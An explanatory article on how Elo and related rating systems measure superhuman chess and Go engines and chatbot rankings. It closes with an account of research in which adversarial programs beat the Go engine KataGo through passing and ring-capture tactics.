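# Elo ratings and adversarial play as measures of superhuman game-playing AI

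## What an Elo rating measures and why it has no human ceiling

The Elo rating system estimates the relative strength of players from the results of their games. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised the system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. People now use versions of it to rate players of Go, tennis and many video games, as well as engines, the programs that play chess or Go. The best engines have far higher ratings than any human on the lists that engine testers compile.

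Elo ratings are calculated from game results, so they don't require an examiner who can judge the moves. The rules of chess settle whether a king is in checkmate, and the rules of Go settle who holds more of the board, so a child can record the result of a game whose moves no living person understands. Most other tests of skill depend on an examiner. A teacher who marks a student's chess moves can reward a good move only by recognising it as good. Once the student sees further than the teacher, a brilliant move and a blunder may look alike to the teacher, and the marks no longer measure much of the student's skill.

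### From results to numbers

Let A and B be two players with ratings Ra and Rb. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The score that A can expect from one game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

With equal ratings the exponent is zero and E is ½. After the game, A's new rating is

Ra + K × (S − E)

where S is the score A actually made and K sets how far a single game can move a rating. For top players K is 10. A player on 2800 who meets one on 2600 therefore expects 0.76: a win brings 2.4 points, a draw costs 2.6 and a loss costs 7.6. Someone whose rating is too low keeps scoring better than the formula predicts, and gains points until the rating catches up.

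The formula is a form of the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model, every player has a single strength, and the odds of A beating B are A's strength divided by B's. Elo's scale uses the logarithm of strength, which turns the ratio into a difference. The 400 in the formula sets the unit, so that each 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by ten.

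| Lead in points | Odds for the stronger player | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

### How the scale passes the best human

In the Elo model, odds multiply along a chain of players. If A's odds against B are 3.2 to 1, and B's odds against C are the same, the model puts A's odds against C at about 10 to 1, even if A and C have never played each other. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) calls this the product rule.

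If a world champion is rated 2850, an engine that scores 76% against the champion should be rated 3050. A second engine that scores 76% against the first should be rated 3250, and two more steps of the same size lead to a third engine at 3450 and a fourth at 3650. The fourth engine is 800 points above the champion, so by the Elo formula it should score 99% against the champion. Only the first engine had to play the champion, who serves as the anchor, a player of known strength who ties the engines to the human scale. Each later engine is compared with one of similar strength, which takes only a modest number of games. Comparisons between engines eventually become necessary, because engines that learn from games against themselves can become so much stronger than humans that other engines are their only real opposition, as Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) remark in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*.

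Any ceiling on Elo ratings in a game is set by perfect play. In Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides, a program called MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) therefore sets perfect play at zero and rates every other player relative to it. Chess and full-size Go have no such reference player, so nobody knows how far today's engines are from perfect play.

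### What the number leaves out

A rating belongs to a pool, the set of players whose games against one another determine the ratings. In April 2018, FIDE rated the American player Tatev Abrahamyan 2366, and the United States Chess Federation rated her 2473. Both ratings were correct within their own pools, and the difference between them gives no information about how well she played.

The zero point is arbitrary too. Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction, since only differences enter the formula. FIDE (2023) describes its scale as "an arbitrary one" in its regulations. A whole pool can therefore improve while its ratings stay the same, because an improvement that everyone shares cancels out of every difference. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, looked for this effect in 3.9 million classical chess games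 from 2015 to 2023. In September 2020 a much stronger version of the free engine Stockfish came out, and anyone could study with it. The median rating barely moved, from 1951 before the pandemic to 1928 after it. But draws, which are more common among stronger players, rose from about 24% of games to about 28%. Judged by draws alone, a player rated 2000 after the pandemic resembled one rated 2144 before it. The researchers had no record of who studied with an engine, so the link between Stockfish and the improvement is an inference.

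Draws also compress rating differences. If one engine wins 10 of 100 games against another and draws the other 90, it scores 55%, which gives it a lead of only 35 points even though the weaker engine never won. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* calls a model with only wins and losses restrictive for this reason, but judges the model's approximations fairly reasonable.

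When a match is lopsided, one lucky game can change the estimated rating gap by 120 points or more. A score of 98 out of 100 implies a lead of 676 points, 99 implies 798, and a perfect 100 implies an infinite lead. FIDE's regulations list the gap for a perfect score as a notional 800 points because the true figure is indeterminate. For years, FIDE also treated any gap above 400 points as 400 when it updated ratings. It changed that rule from October 2025 for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 grandmasters.

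The most important property of a rating for judging engines is that it averages over the opponents a player has met. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that Elo ratings settle where each player's total predicted score equals its total actual score. Because only the totals count, an engine that scores 99% against each of a hundred opponents can end up with nearly the same rating as one that wins every game against ninety-nine of them and loses every game to the hundredth. An opponent outside the rating pool has no effect on the rating, even if it could reliably beat the engine.

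### Whether one number per player is enough

Everything so far assumes that a single number can describe a player. This requires results to be transitive: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. If three players each stick to a different throw, each beats one rival every time and loses to the other every time, so all three score 50% and receive the same rating. The formula then predicts an even game in all three pairings, although every result is certain, and playing more games does not correct the error. Balduzzi and colleagues show that ratings can reproduce a table of results if and only if the logarithms of the odds sum to zero around every loop of three players. Results among Go programs sometimes violate this condition, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites work reporting that results in human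 chess do too.

The model can fail even without a loop. Suppose A scores 76% against B, B scores 76% against C, and A also scores 76% against C. The three have a clear order, but the product rule predicts that A would score 91% against C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games tend to be transitive without being additive. So the fourth engine on the ladder could be the best player on it and still score well below 99% against the champion, even with every link measured correctly.

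Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of real results, including 11.6 million online chess games and 12.9 million online Go games. For most of the sets, they split the games randomly into halves, fitted ratings to one half, and added those ratings to a model of the other half. If Bradley-Terry were true, the added ratings would not have improved that model. They did improve it, and the tests rejected Bradley-Terry on all eight sets.

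Tang and colleagues then tested how well different rating systems forecast each game from the games before it. The systems built to handle loops mostly did no better than simpler ones. In tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft and renju (a relative of five-in-a-row), plain Elo beat a version that gives each player several numbers. The more complex version narrowly beat Elo in chess and Go, but TrueSkill, which also ranks players by one number and adds a measure of uncertainty, beat both. They attribute these results to sparse data. The chess set held 185,000 players with about 125 games each, and nearly all pairs had never met, so there was little data for fitting a more complex model. In Hearthstone, a card game with 27 types of deck in the data and about 4,600 games for each, the more complex model won.

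Engine testing looks more like the Hearthstone case, with few players and very many games, so the favorable findings about plain Elo apply only partly. An earlier study that Tang and colleagues cite found that Bradley-Terry fitted the results of about 200 chess programs poorly. Tang and colleagues also show that Elo can put players in the wrong order when some pairings occur far more often than others, even if the true order is consistent. Elo is still hard to replace in practice. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, found it consistently reliable at ranking AI agents from limited data, although a newer method did clearly better on results from Atari games.

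Balduzzi and colleagues proposed multidimensional Elo to account for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In its simplest form, each player has a rating and a point (x, y) on a plane, and the predicted log-odds of A beating B are the rating difference plus xA·yB − yA·xB. The added term changes sign when the two players swap places, as it must, and it can represent cycles. For example, if rock, paper and scissors have equal ratings and are evenly spaced on a circle around the origin, each is predicted to beat one neighbour and lose to the other. On eight Go programs, the added term cut the error in predicted win rates by more than half, though it also gave the model more parameters to fit.

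*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different fault, that Elo ratings depend on which players enter. If a second rock player joins a rock-paper-scissors tournament, paper wins two games in three and scissors only one in three, so Elo ranks paper first, even though each throw still beats the same throw as before. Deviation ratings start from an equilibrium, a mix of choices that no player can improve on by switching, and rate each choice by how much a player would lose by switching to it. Rock, paper and scissors all get zero, the highest possible rating, however many copies of rock enter. The drawback is that these ratings can't be converted into an expected score between two given players, which was the attraction of Elo. Neither this fix nor the previous one provides results against untested opponents.

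### When votes decide the contest

The same arithmetic ranks language models. Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, shows each visitor two anonymous models' answers to the visitor's own question and asks which is better. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the method, and Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site uses the votes to compute a Bradley-Terry rating, which is similar to chess Elo. The formula sets no upper limit on a model's score, but each contest is decided by a person's opinion, so the score depends on human judgment in a way that a chess rating does not.

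Unlike a checkmate, a user's vote for the better answer can be wrong, and its reliability depends a great deal on what the user knows. For *Search Arena* (2025), a study of models that search the web, three experts judged 100 of the same contests as users did. Excluding ties, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Users often missed the errors, and two picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, and one case points the other way, with a user who was an expert on Italian comics pressing the model until it made something up.

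In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found that answers with more bold text and more varied vocabulary won more often in Compar:IA, the French government's arena. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by ten or more places in the ranking. However, good answers may also tend to be well presented, and comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better.

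Voters find it easier to compare answers than to grade them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tracked 1.26 million Arena votes on models whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs of models that met often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But when voters picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend during 2024. The product rule is slightly less reliable. Bakshi and colleagues found that the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for such effects within model families hardly changed the ranking.

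Even a stable ranking based on human votes measures voters' preferences. If voters cannot tell a correct proof from a subtly wrong one, they choose the clearer layout or pick by chance, and collecting more votes only makes the rating a more precise measure of those choices. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gives the subjectivity of human judges as a reason for Game Arena, a platform where language models play chess and other games against one another. Games give a clear signal of success and get harder as the opponents improve. According to the announcement, specialised engines such as Stockfish would beat all the leading language models of the day.

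## How chess and Go engines came to be rated above every human

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. One match against one person is weak evidence for a rating, and IBM retired the machine afterwards. The ratings that now put chess engines hundreds of points above every human come from hobbyists, who for years ran engines against one another on ordinary computers and published the results as lists.

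### Rating lists for chess engines

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) kept one of the best-known lists of engine ratings until the end of 2023. Its testers played thousands of games between programs, on standard hardware and at tournament speed, and calculated an Elo rating with an error margin for each program. Games between engines can't show how their ratings compare with human ratings, so in 2000 SSDF calibrated its list with games that programs had played against people. People still won or drew many games against engines, so the results were informative. At the end of that year the top engine, Fritz 6, was rated 2607, a grandmaster's rating.

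In 2006 the engine Rybka reached 2902, above Kasparov's peak of 2851, then the highest rating any human had achieved. Leela Chess Zero topped the final list with 3586, almost 1,000 points above Fritz 6, and the whole increase came from engines beating other engines.

Each entry on a rating list such as SSDF's is a program running on a particular machine. SSDF's top rating jumped from 2935 to 3238 between 2007 and 2008, but the testers had moved to both a much faster computer and a newer version of Rybka, and the list can't show how much each change contributed. By 2010 the same version on the same computer had slipped to 3227 because the pool of rated programs had changed.

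The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), another volunteer project, are not calibrated against humans. In 2025 CCRL rated Stockfish a little above 3600. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, the highest of any human, is 2882. If the two scales were comparable, Stockfish's lead of more than 700 points would mean that Carlsen could expect to score less than 2% in a match.

The best engines are undoubtedly stronger than Carlsen, but subtracting his rating from theirs is an unreliable way to measure the gap, because the ratings come from separate pools. SSDF's figures are a better basis because they were anchored to human ratings, but that anchor dates from 2000, and engines have improved greatly since. If games between engines exaggerate each improvement by a tenth, about 100 of every 1,000 points gained are spurious. The true gap could also be larger than the subtraction suggests, because the best engines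 draw most of their games with one another, which brings their ratings closer together.

Frequent draws can keep an Elo gap small, as AlphaZero's match against Stockfish shows. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play, given only the rules. In the 1,000-game chess match that DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score was 57.45%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of only 52 points. AlphaZero won 96% of the 161 games that had a winner, a share that would convert to 565 points. The smaller figure is the proper Elo gap because it predicts the score of another match between the two, but it is a poor guide to how thoroughly AlphaZero outplayed Stockfish in the games that had a winner. DeepMind never released the program, so the public lists never rated it. Stockfish's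 developers later added a neural network of their own.

### How AlphaGo's ratings were tied to people

Go engines took longer than chess engines to surpass humans. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015. Fortune (2016) reported that experts had previously expected a program that could beat a professional to be at least another decade away. AlphaGo combined neural networks, which suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, with a search that looks ahead through the positions that could follow. DeepMind published ratings for successive versions of AlphaGo in *Nature* in 2016 and 2017.

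| Version | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3144 | beat Fan Hui 5–0 (2015) |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3739 | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 (2016) |
| AlphaGo Master | 4858 | beat Ke Jie 3–0 (2017) |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5185 | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

The 2016 paper anchored its scale to Fan Hui's rating of 2908. For the 2017 paper, DeepMind also included results from the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. The researchers explained that without these results, games between versions of AlphaGo would have made the ratings unrealistically high, as tends to happen when engines are rated only against each other.

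The rating gap between the top two programs is well measured. Their 89–11 score implies a lead of 363 points, close to the 327 in the table. The gap between programs and humans is much less certain. Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, lost to AlphaGo 4–1, winning only the fourth game. That score implies a lead of about 240 points for AlphaGo, but with five games the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 160 points below Lee to more than 900 above him. Ke Jie was the world's top-ranked player when he lost in 2017, but that match had only three games, so it is even weaker evidence. Better evidence came that January, when Master played 60 fast games online against leading professionals and won them all. This record supports a true win rate of at least 94%, or a lead of about 480 points, though only at speeds that favour a machine.

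### Placing KataGo on the human scale

KataGo, a free engine that David Wu released in 2019, uses AlphaZero's method and became the strongest Go program available to the public. It never played a match like AlphaGo's against Lee Sedol. Before attacking KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) had to establish how strong it was. They used a chain of comparisons starting from ELF OpenGo, an engine that had beaten four top-30 professionals 20–0, and gave the ratings on the scale of goratings.org, a website that rates the world's professionals.

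| Player | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo prototype, 80,000 visits | 20–0 against professionals | 4245 or more |
| ELF OpenGo final version, 80,000 visits | about 150 points above the prototype | 4395 or more |
| KataGo's 2019 network, 80,000 visits | slightly better than ELF OpenGo when both had 1,600 visits | 4395 or more |
| KataGo's 2019 network, 1,600 visits | less search costs about 834 points | about 3561 |
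| KataGo's later network, no search | won 27 of 3,200 games against the player above | about 2738 |
| KataGo's later network, 8 visits | gains about 325 points from search | about 3063 |
| KataGo's later network, 512 visits | gains about 1,762 points from search | about 4500 |

The visits in the table are the number of positions an engine examines before each move. With no search, KataGo plays the move its network rates highest.

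Only the first row uses games against human players. The world's top player at the time had a rating of 3845. Wang and colleagues assumed that ELF OpenGo would beat that player at least 90% of the time, and added 400 points. They acknowledge in a footnote that its record of twenty wins in twenty games doesn't quite justify this. An engine with a true win rate of 83.16% would still win twenty in a row one time in forty, so at the usual 95% confidence level the record only supports a win rate of at least 83%. That rate corresponds to a lead of 277 points, 123 fewer than the 400 they added. The opponents were also ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world in 2019, whereas 3845 was the rating of the world's number one about three years later, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea. Shin was one of the four opponents and had lost five of the twenty games.

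Subtracting 123 points leaves KataGo at 4377 with 512 visits. If the four professionals were on average 200 points weaker than Shin was later, subtracting another 200 still leaves KataGo more than 300 points above him. KataGo would be level with him only if the first link were wrong by 655 points. ELF OpenGo would then have been about 250 points weaker than the top human, and would have had almost no chance of winning 20–0.

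The other links depend on transitivity, which Wang and colleagues call a critical assumption. They also assume that two networks of equal strength at 1,600 visits remain equal at 80,000. The chain goes down 1,657 points, from a deeply searching engine to a network with no search, and then back up 1,762 points to the same network with 512 visits. If every gap between engines in the chain were a quarter too big, the errors on the way down and back up would nearly cancel, and KataGo at 512 visits would drop only from 4500 to about 4449. KataGo without search would rise from 2738 to about 3039, so its rating is the one in the chain that most needs an outside check.

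Wang and colleagues found such a check on KGS, a website where people and programs play Go. Bots running a slightly older KataGo network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th there, among people who ranked roughly 6th to 78th in Europe. This fits the chain's estimate of weak professional strength. KGS ranks are somewhat unreliable because people play casually, some cheat with engines, and a person can replay the same bot until they find a weakness. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero without search a rating of 3055, which is broadly similar, though the scales aren't directly comparable.

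### A rating belongs to a network and its search

The last three rows of the table describe the same KataGo network with different amounts of search. With no search, it plays at the level of a weak professional. With 8 visits, it would rank somewhere in the world's top 500, and Wang and colleagues estimate that with more than about 128 visits it is stronger than every human. A rating for KataGo is therefore meaningless without the number of visits.

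More search raises KataGo's rating substantially, though the gain per doubling appears to shrink. Increasing the search from 8 visits to 512, or six doublings, adds about 1,440 Elo points, or 240 per doubling. For the older network, increasing it from 1,600 visits to 80,000 adds about 150 per doubling. These gains come from games between KataGo networks, so a human opponent might not notice all of them.

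Poor anchors can distort a rating more than anything in KataGo's chain. Wang and colleagues also tried to rate a copy of AlphaZero that plays Go with 800 visits and has never faced a human or KataGo. When they used GNU Go, an old program of modest amateur strength, as the anchor, they got 3174, about the top 300 in the world. When they used Pachi, a stronger program, they got 3419 with one of Pachi's search settings and 3813 with another, the latter just below the world number one. A fourth estimate, made through the AlphaGo versions, put the copy slightly above Lee Sedol.

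These estimates of one unchanged engine differ by up to 640 points because they span such large rating gaps. The copy is 1,868 points above the weaker setting of Pachi, which means odds of about 47,000 to 1, too long to measure directly. A small error in Pachi's rating, or a slight distortion in the scale, grows over such a gap. The estimate based on Lee Sedol avoids the weak programs but compares players with one second of thinking time, while Lee had two hours. Engines lose strength at a fairly steady rate as their time shrinks, but a person with one second can barely play Go.

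### Handicaps as a second measure

When one side wins every game without a handicap, more games show little except that the gap in strength is large. Go players have long used handicaps to measure such gaps. The weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, and the number of stones that makes the games roughly even measures the gap. The handicap brings the score back towards 50%, where each result gives the most information.

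Chess has a rougher form of handicap, in which the stronger side starts without a pawn or a piece. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost 2½–1½ to the engine Komodo in four games that each began with a different advantage for him, such as an extra pawn. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon had an extra knight against Komodo and won 5–1. These results suggest that a grandmaster needed more than a pawn but less than a knight to play Komodo evenly, although both matches were short and engines have improved since. Chess has no small, equal steps between a pawn and a knight, so the result is hard to express as a number.

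The most important recent test came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, still the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, each with two handicap stones.

| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4½ points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11½ points | 221 |

The conditions also helped Shin in other ways. He had five hours for each game plus a final 30-second period, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分*, 2026). The engine ran on four RTX 3090s, graphics cards first sold in 2020. It also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026).

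A two-stone handicap is worth about 17 points of territory, and the computer's estimate of Shin's chances at the start of each of the first two games was 99%. He still lost the first. KataGo surprised him in the opening, his lead began to shrink after move 70, and by move 102 it was gone. Such an estimate comes from a network trained on games between equally strong engines, so it is a fair guide to how KataGo would do with two extra stones but much less reliable for a person playing against KataGo with them.

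In the second game Shin switched to a long, well-known sequence that filled nearly a quarter of the board by move 53 and left the engine less room to complicate the game. At move 160 he cut off a group of white stones, which raised his lead from 6 points to 8 but made the position messier, and his estimated chance of winning later fell as low as 89%. He told reporters that at one stage he thought he was losing. He kept the third game quieter still, and it never became a real fight. Shin won partly because he was good at protecting a lead, which is a narrower skill than playing Go well from an empty board.

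Few people had expected this. Before the match, Korean observers thought a single win would be a success, and KataGo had overwhelmed professionals who were given two stones, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 relayed in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Lee Sedol has said that he lost to AI even with two stones, and barely won when it had 20 seconds a move and he had unlimited time, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*.

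The result puts the gap between KataGo and the best human at around two stones, on that hardware and with those time limits. This estimate is imprecise because a 2–1 score over three games is compatible with a true winning chance anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

The result doesn't contradict the ratings. With KataGo at 4500 and Shin at 3845, the Elo formula gives Shin a little over a 2% chance in an even game, and KataGo almost certainly examined far more than 512 positions a move in Seoul. The match didn't test that prediction, because none of the games was even. The Elo value of a two-stone handicap depends on how strong the players are. In the European Go Federation's rating system, amateur ranks are 100 points apart, and by tradition one rank equals one stone. Under the federation's formula, a player two ranks above a 2-dan amateur should win 80% of even games, equivalent to a lead of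 about 240 Elo points. Just below the level of Europe's best professional, the same gap gives 92%, or about 430 Elo points. Stronger players waste less of a head start, so each stone is worth more Elo points. The formula has a built-in ceiling that makes it unusable near Shin's level, but the trend makes it quite believable that two stones could offset a lead of 600 Elo points or more.

Some of the coverage was easy to misread. 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) called Shin the first human to break through KataGo's wall in its headline and did not mention his two handicap stones until the summary. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* also left the handicap out of its headline, and it opened by calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, on 21 July, although he had already beaten it on 19 July. By 2023, a member of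 Wang's team had beaten KataGo without any handicap stones by copying a strategy from a program that loses to amateurs.

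## How programs that play Go badly learned to beat KataGo

KataGo's rating doesn't measure how it would do against the opponent best suited to beating it, and that opponent might lose to almost everyone else. Game theorists measure this kind of weakness by a player's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent would gain against that player than it would if both sides played perfectly.

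### Measuring the worst case

Let a win be worth 1 and a loss −1. The exploitability of a player P is

exploitability(P) = u(B, P) − v

Here B is the best response to P, meaning the opponent that gets the best results against P. B's average result against P is u(B, P), and v is the result B would get if both sides played perfectly. Nobody knows v for either colour in Go, but the two values cancel if B plays each colour in half the games, because White's value is the negative of Black's. If B wins a fraction w of those games and there are no draws, the exploitability of P is 2w − 1. It ranges from 0, when no opponent can win more than half the games, to 1, when some opponent wins them all.

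In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock would earn the same Elo rating against random throwers as a player who also throws at random. But always throwing rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time, while throwing at random has an exploitability of 0.

Computing exploitability exactly can require searching every line of play. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers managed this in 2011 for a two-player form of poker with about 10^14 decision points, but that Go has about 10^170. A lower bound is much easier to get, because the best opponent does at least as well as any opponent that someone has found. An opponent that wins 90% of its games against an engine proves that the engine's exploitability is at least 0.8, but failing to find such an opponent doesn't prove that its exploitability is lower.

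Timbers and colleagues trained Go programs to beat two versions of AlphaZero, which differed in how they learned to estimate winning chances. One version beat the other in about 77% of games, a lead of 207 Elo points. Yet the trained opponents won about 40% of games against the stronger version and only 20% against the weaker one. Training in stages against AlphaZero with more and more search raised the win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues interpret those results as a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits, where its strength relative to humans is uncertain.

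Exploitability measures how a player does against the opponent best able to beat it, so a brilliant engine with one losing line that an opponent can always force is as exploitable as a player who resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues give an example from a small poker game, where a fairly sophisticated strategy had an exploitability of 1.01, slightly worse than the 1 for always folding. The sophisticated strategy was nevertheless harder for their program to exploit. How hard it was to find a winning opponent is therefore worth reporting alongside that opponent's win rate.

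### Training against a frozen engine

Wang and colleagues adapted self-play, the method that had produced KataGo. In ordinary self-play both sides improve together. Here KataGo's network stayed fixed while a second program, the adversary, trained against it. The researchers could give KataGo's network any position and see which moves it preferred, but they didn't use its numerical weights. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has this much access. The adversary's network started from random weights and needed only about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's.

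The adversary played many games against KataGo and learned only from positions where it was the adversary's turn. An engine in self-play can learn from every move because it made all of them. If the adversary had also learned from KataGo's moves, it would have been learning to imitate KataGo.

The look-ahead search also had to change. To judge a move, an engine has to predict the reply, and in self-play it uses its own network for this. KataGo doesn't reply as the adversary would, so on KataGo's turns in the search, the adversary sampled a reply from the probabilities given by KataGo's network. The search could then find moves that are poor against a sensible opponent but good against KataGo. This method leaves out KataGo's own search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that reran KataGo's full search at each of those turns, but it multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits,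 so they used the first version for most of the work.

A network with random weights loses practically every game to KataGo, which leaves it little to learn from. The adversary could still learn from lost games because KataGo's training method also teaches a network to predict who will own each point of the board. KataGo's developers had also published networks from every stage of its training, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one and move on to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold. For their second attack, Wang and colleagues continued training after the adversary reached the strongest network, giving that network more search in steps up to 131,072 visits.

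Wang and colleagues wanted an adversary that ordinary players could beat. Otherwise, a high win rate against KataGo might have meant only that they had trained a better Go player, not one that exploited a flaw.

### The pass attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when the players pass one after the other, and whoever holds more of the board wins. People usually stop when the outcome is clear, agree on which stones their owner could no longer save, and remove them before counting. Programs need a rule that works without such agreement. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, common in computer Go, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stone borders it.

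The first adversary took one corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo could easily have captured those stones, but it passed, the adversary passed in turn, and the game ended. The corner counted for the adversary, while the stray stones stopped most of KataGo's area from counting. This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which plays at the level of a weak professional. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single V100, a graphics chip widely used in AI research, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. On average, its network predicted a win by about 134 points one move before KataGo lost by 86.

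Go players objected that this was a win on a technicality. In a LessWrong discussion, *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one commenter argued that KataGo would have won the games under any rules that people use, and that a human opponent would want it to pass at that point. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo lost under the rules it was playing by. KataGo was trained on those rules among others, its network receives the current rules as an input, and the researchers had turned off the options that make it pass early to suit people.

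That reply deals with the rules, but the flaw still had little practical importance, because hardly anyone runs KataGo with as little search as the attacks required. With 8 visits, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the pass attack, and with 32 it was safe, because even a short search reaches the position after both sides pass and shows that KataGo would lose. The adversary that simulated KataGo's search, which took more compute, won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

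Wang and colleagues then removed the technicality by barring KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside territory that it could not lose. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained a new adversary against the modified KataGo, again from a random start.

### The cyclic attack

The second adversary wins by capturing stones, so the result doesn't depend on the scoring rules. A group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Otherwise it may have to connect to safe stones elsewhere or capture some of the stones around it.

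Suppose White puts a small clump of stones in an area that Black controls. The clump doesn't have enough room to be made safe, and Black surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. White then gradually builds a wider wall around the ring, which leaves the ring with white stones both inside and outside it. If Black can't connect the ring to other black stones or capture enough white stones to free it, White fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures all of it. The ring can be large enough for its capture to decide the game.

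*Game analysis*, on the research team's website, follows one such game move by move. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. The adversary opened so poorly that by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20 the adversary began to form a square of four stones that looked dead. At move 74 it started on the outer wall, which took more than 100 moves to complete. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved its ring and won by a huge margin, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found, but it lost by 83½ points.

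The table gives the adversary's results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, with and without the ban on passing.

| KataGo's search | Ban on passing | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| none | no | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | no | 50 | 72% |

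The games without the ban matter because the ban created its own weakness. A different adversary learned to set up positions where every move except a pass loses stones. That adversary lost to the ordinary KataGo, but the cyclic attack works on both versions.

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is far above every human on the rating chain. If the adversary played each colour equally often, its 97.3% win rate means KataGo's exploitability at that setting is about 0.95 or more, close to the maximum of 1. The attack took much more compute than the first one, about 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute. Most of the attack's compute went to running KataGo's own search during the later games. An earlier version of the adversary, with about half as much training, won 94% of its games against KataGo with the ban and 4,096 visits.

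### Why more search doesn't rescue KataGo

In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. In one game, the estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, and below 1% again at move 272, just before the adversary captured the ring. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly.

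David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested that the mistake comes from the way KataGo's network passes information about a group from each stone to its neighbours. Around a ring, the information may return to where it started, and if the network can't detect this, it may count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring shape matters. They changed a stone or two to break the ring in a position, leaving the best move and the safety of every group the same, and many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards very differently. The adversary also wins only on boards of at least 12 × 12, the sizes on which it manages to form a ring. This evidence doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice, so Wu's explanation remains a hypothesis.

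Self-play did little to correct KataGo's error. Rings are rare in normal games, and an engine that learns from its own games rarely trains on positions that neither side aims for.

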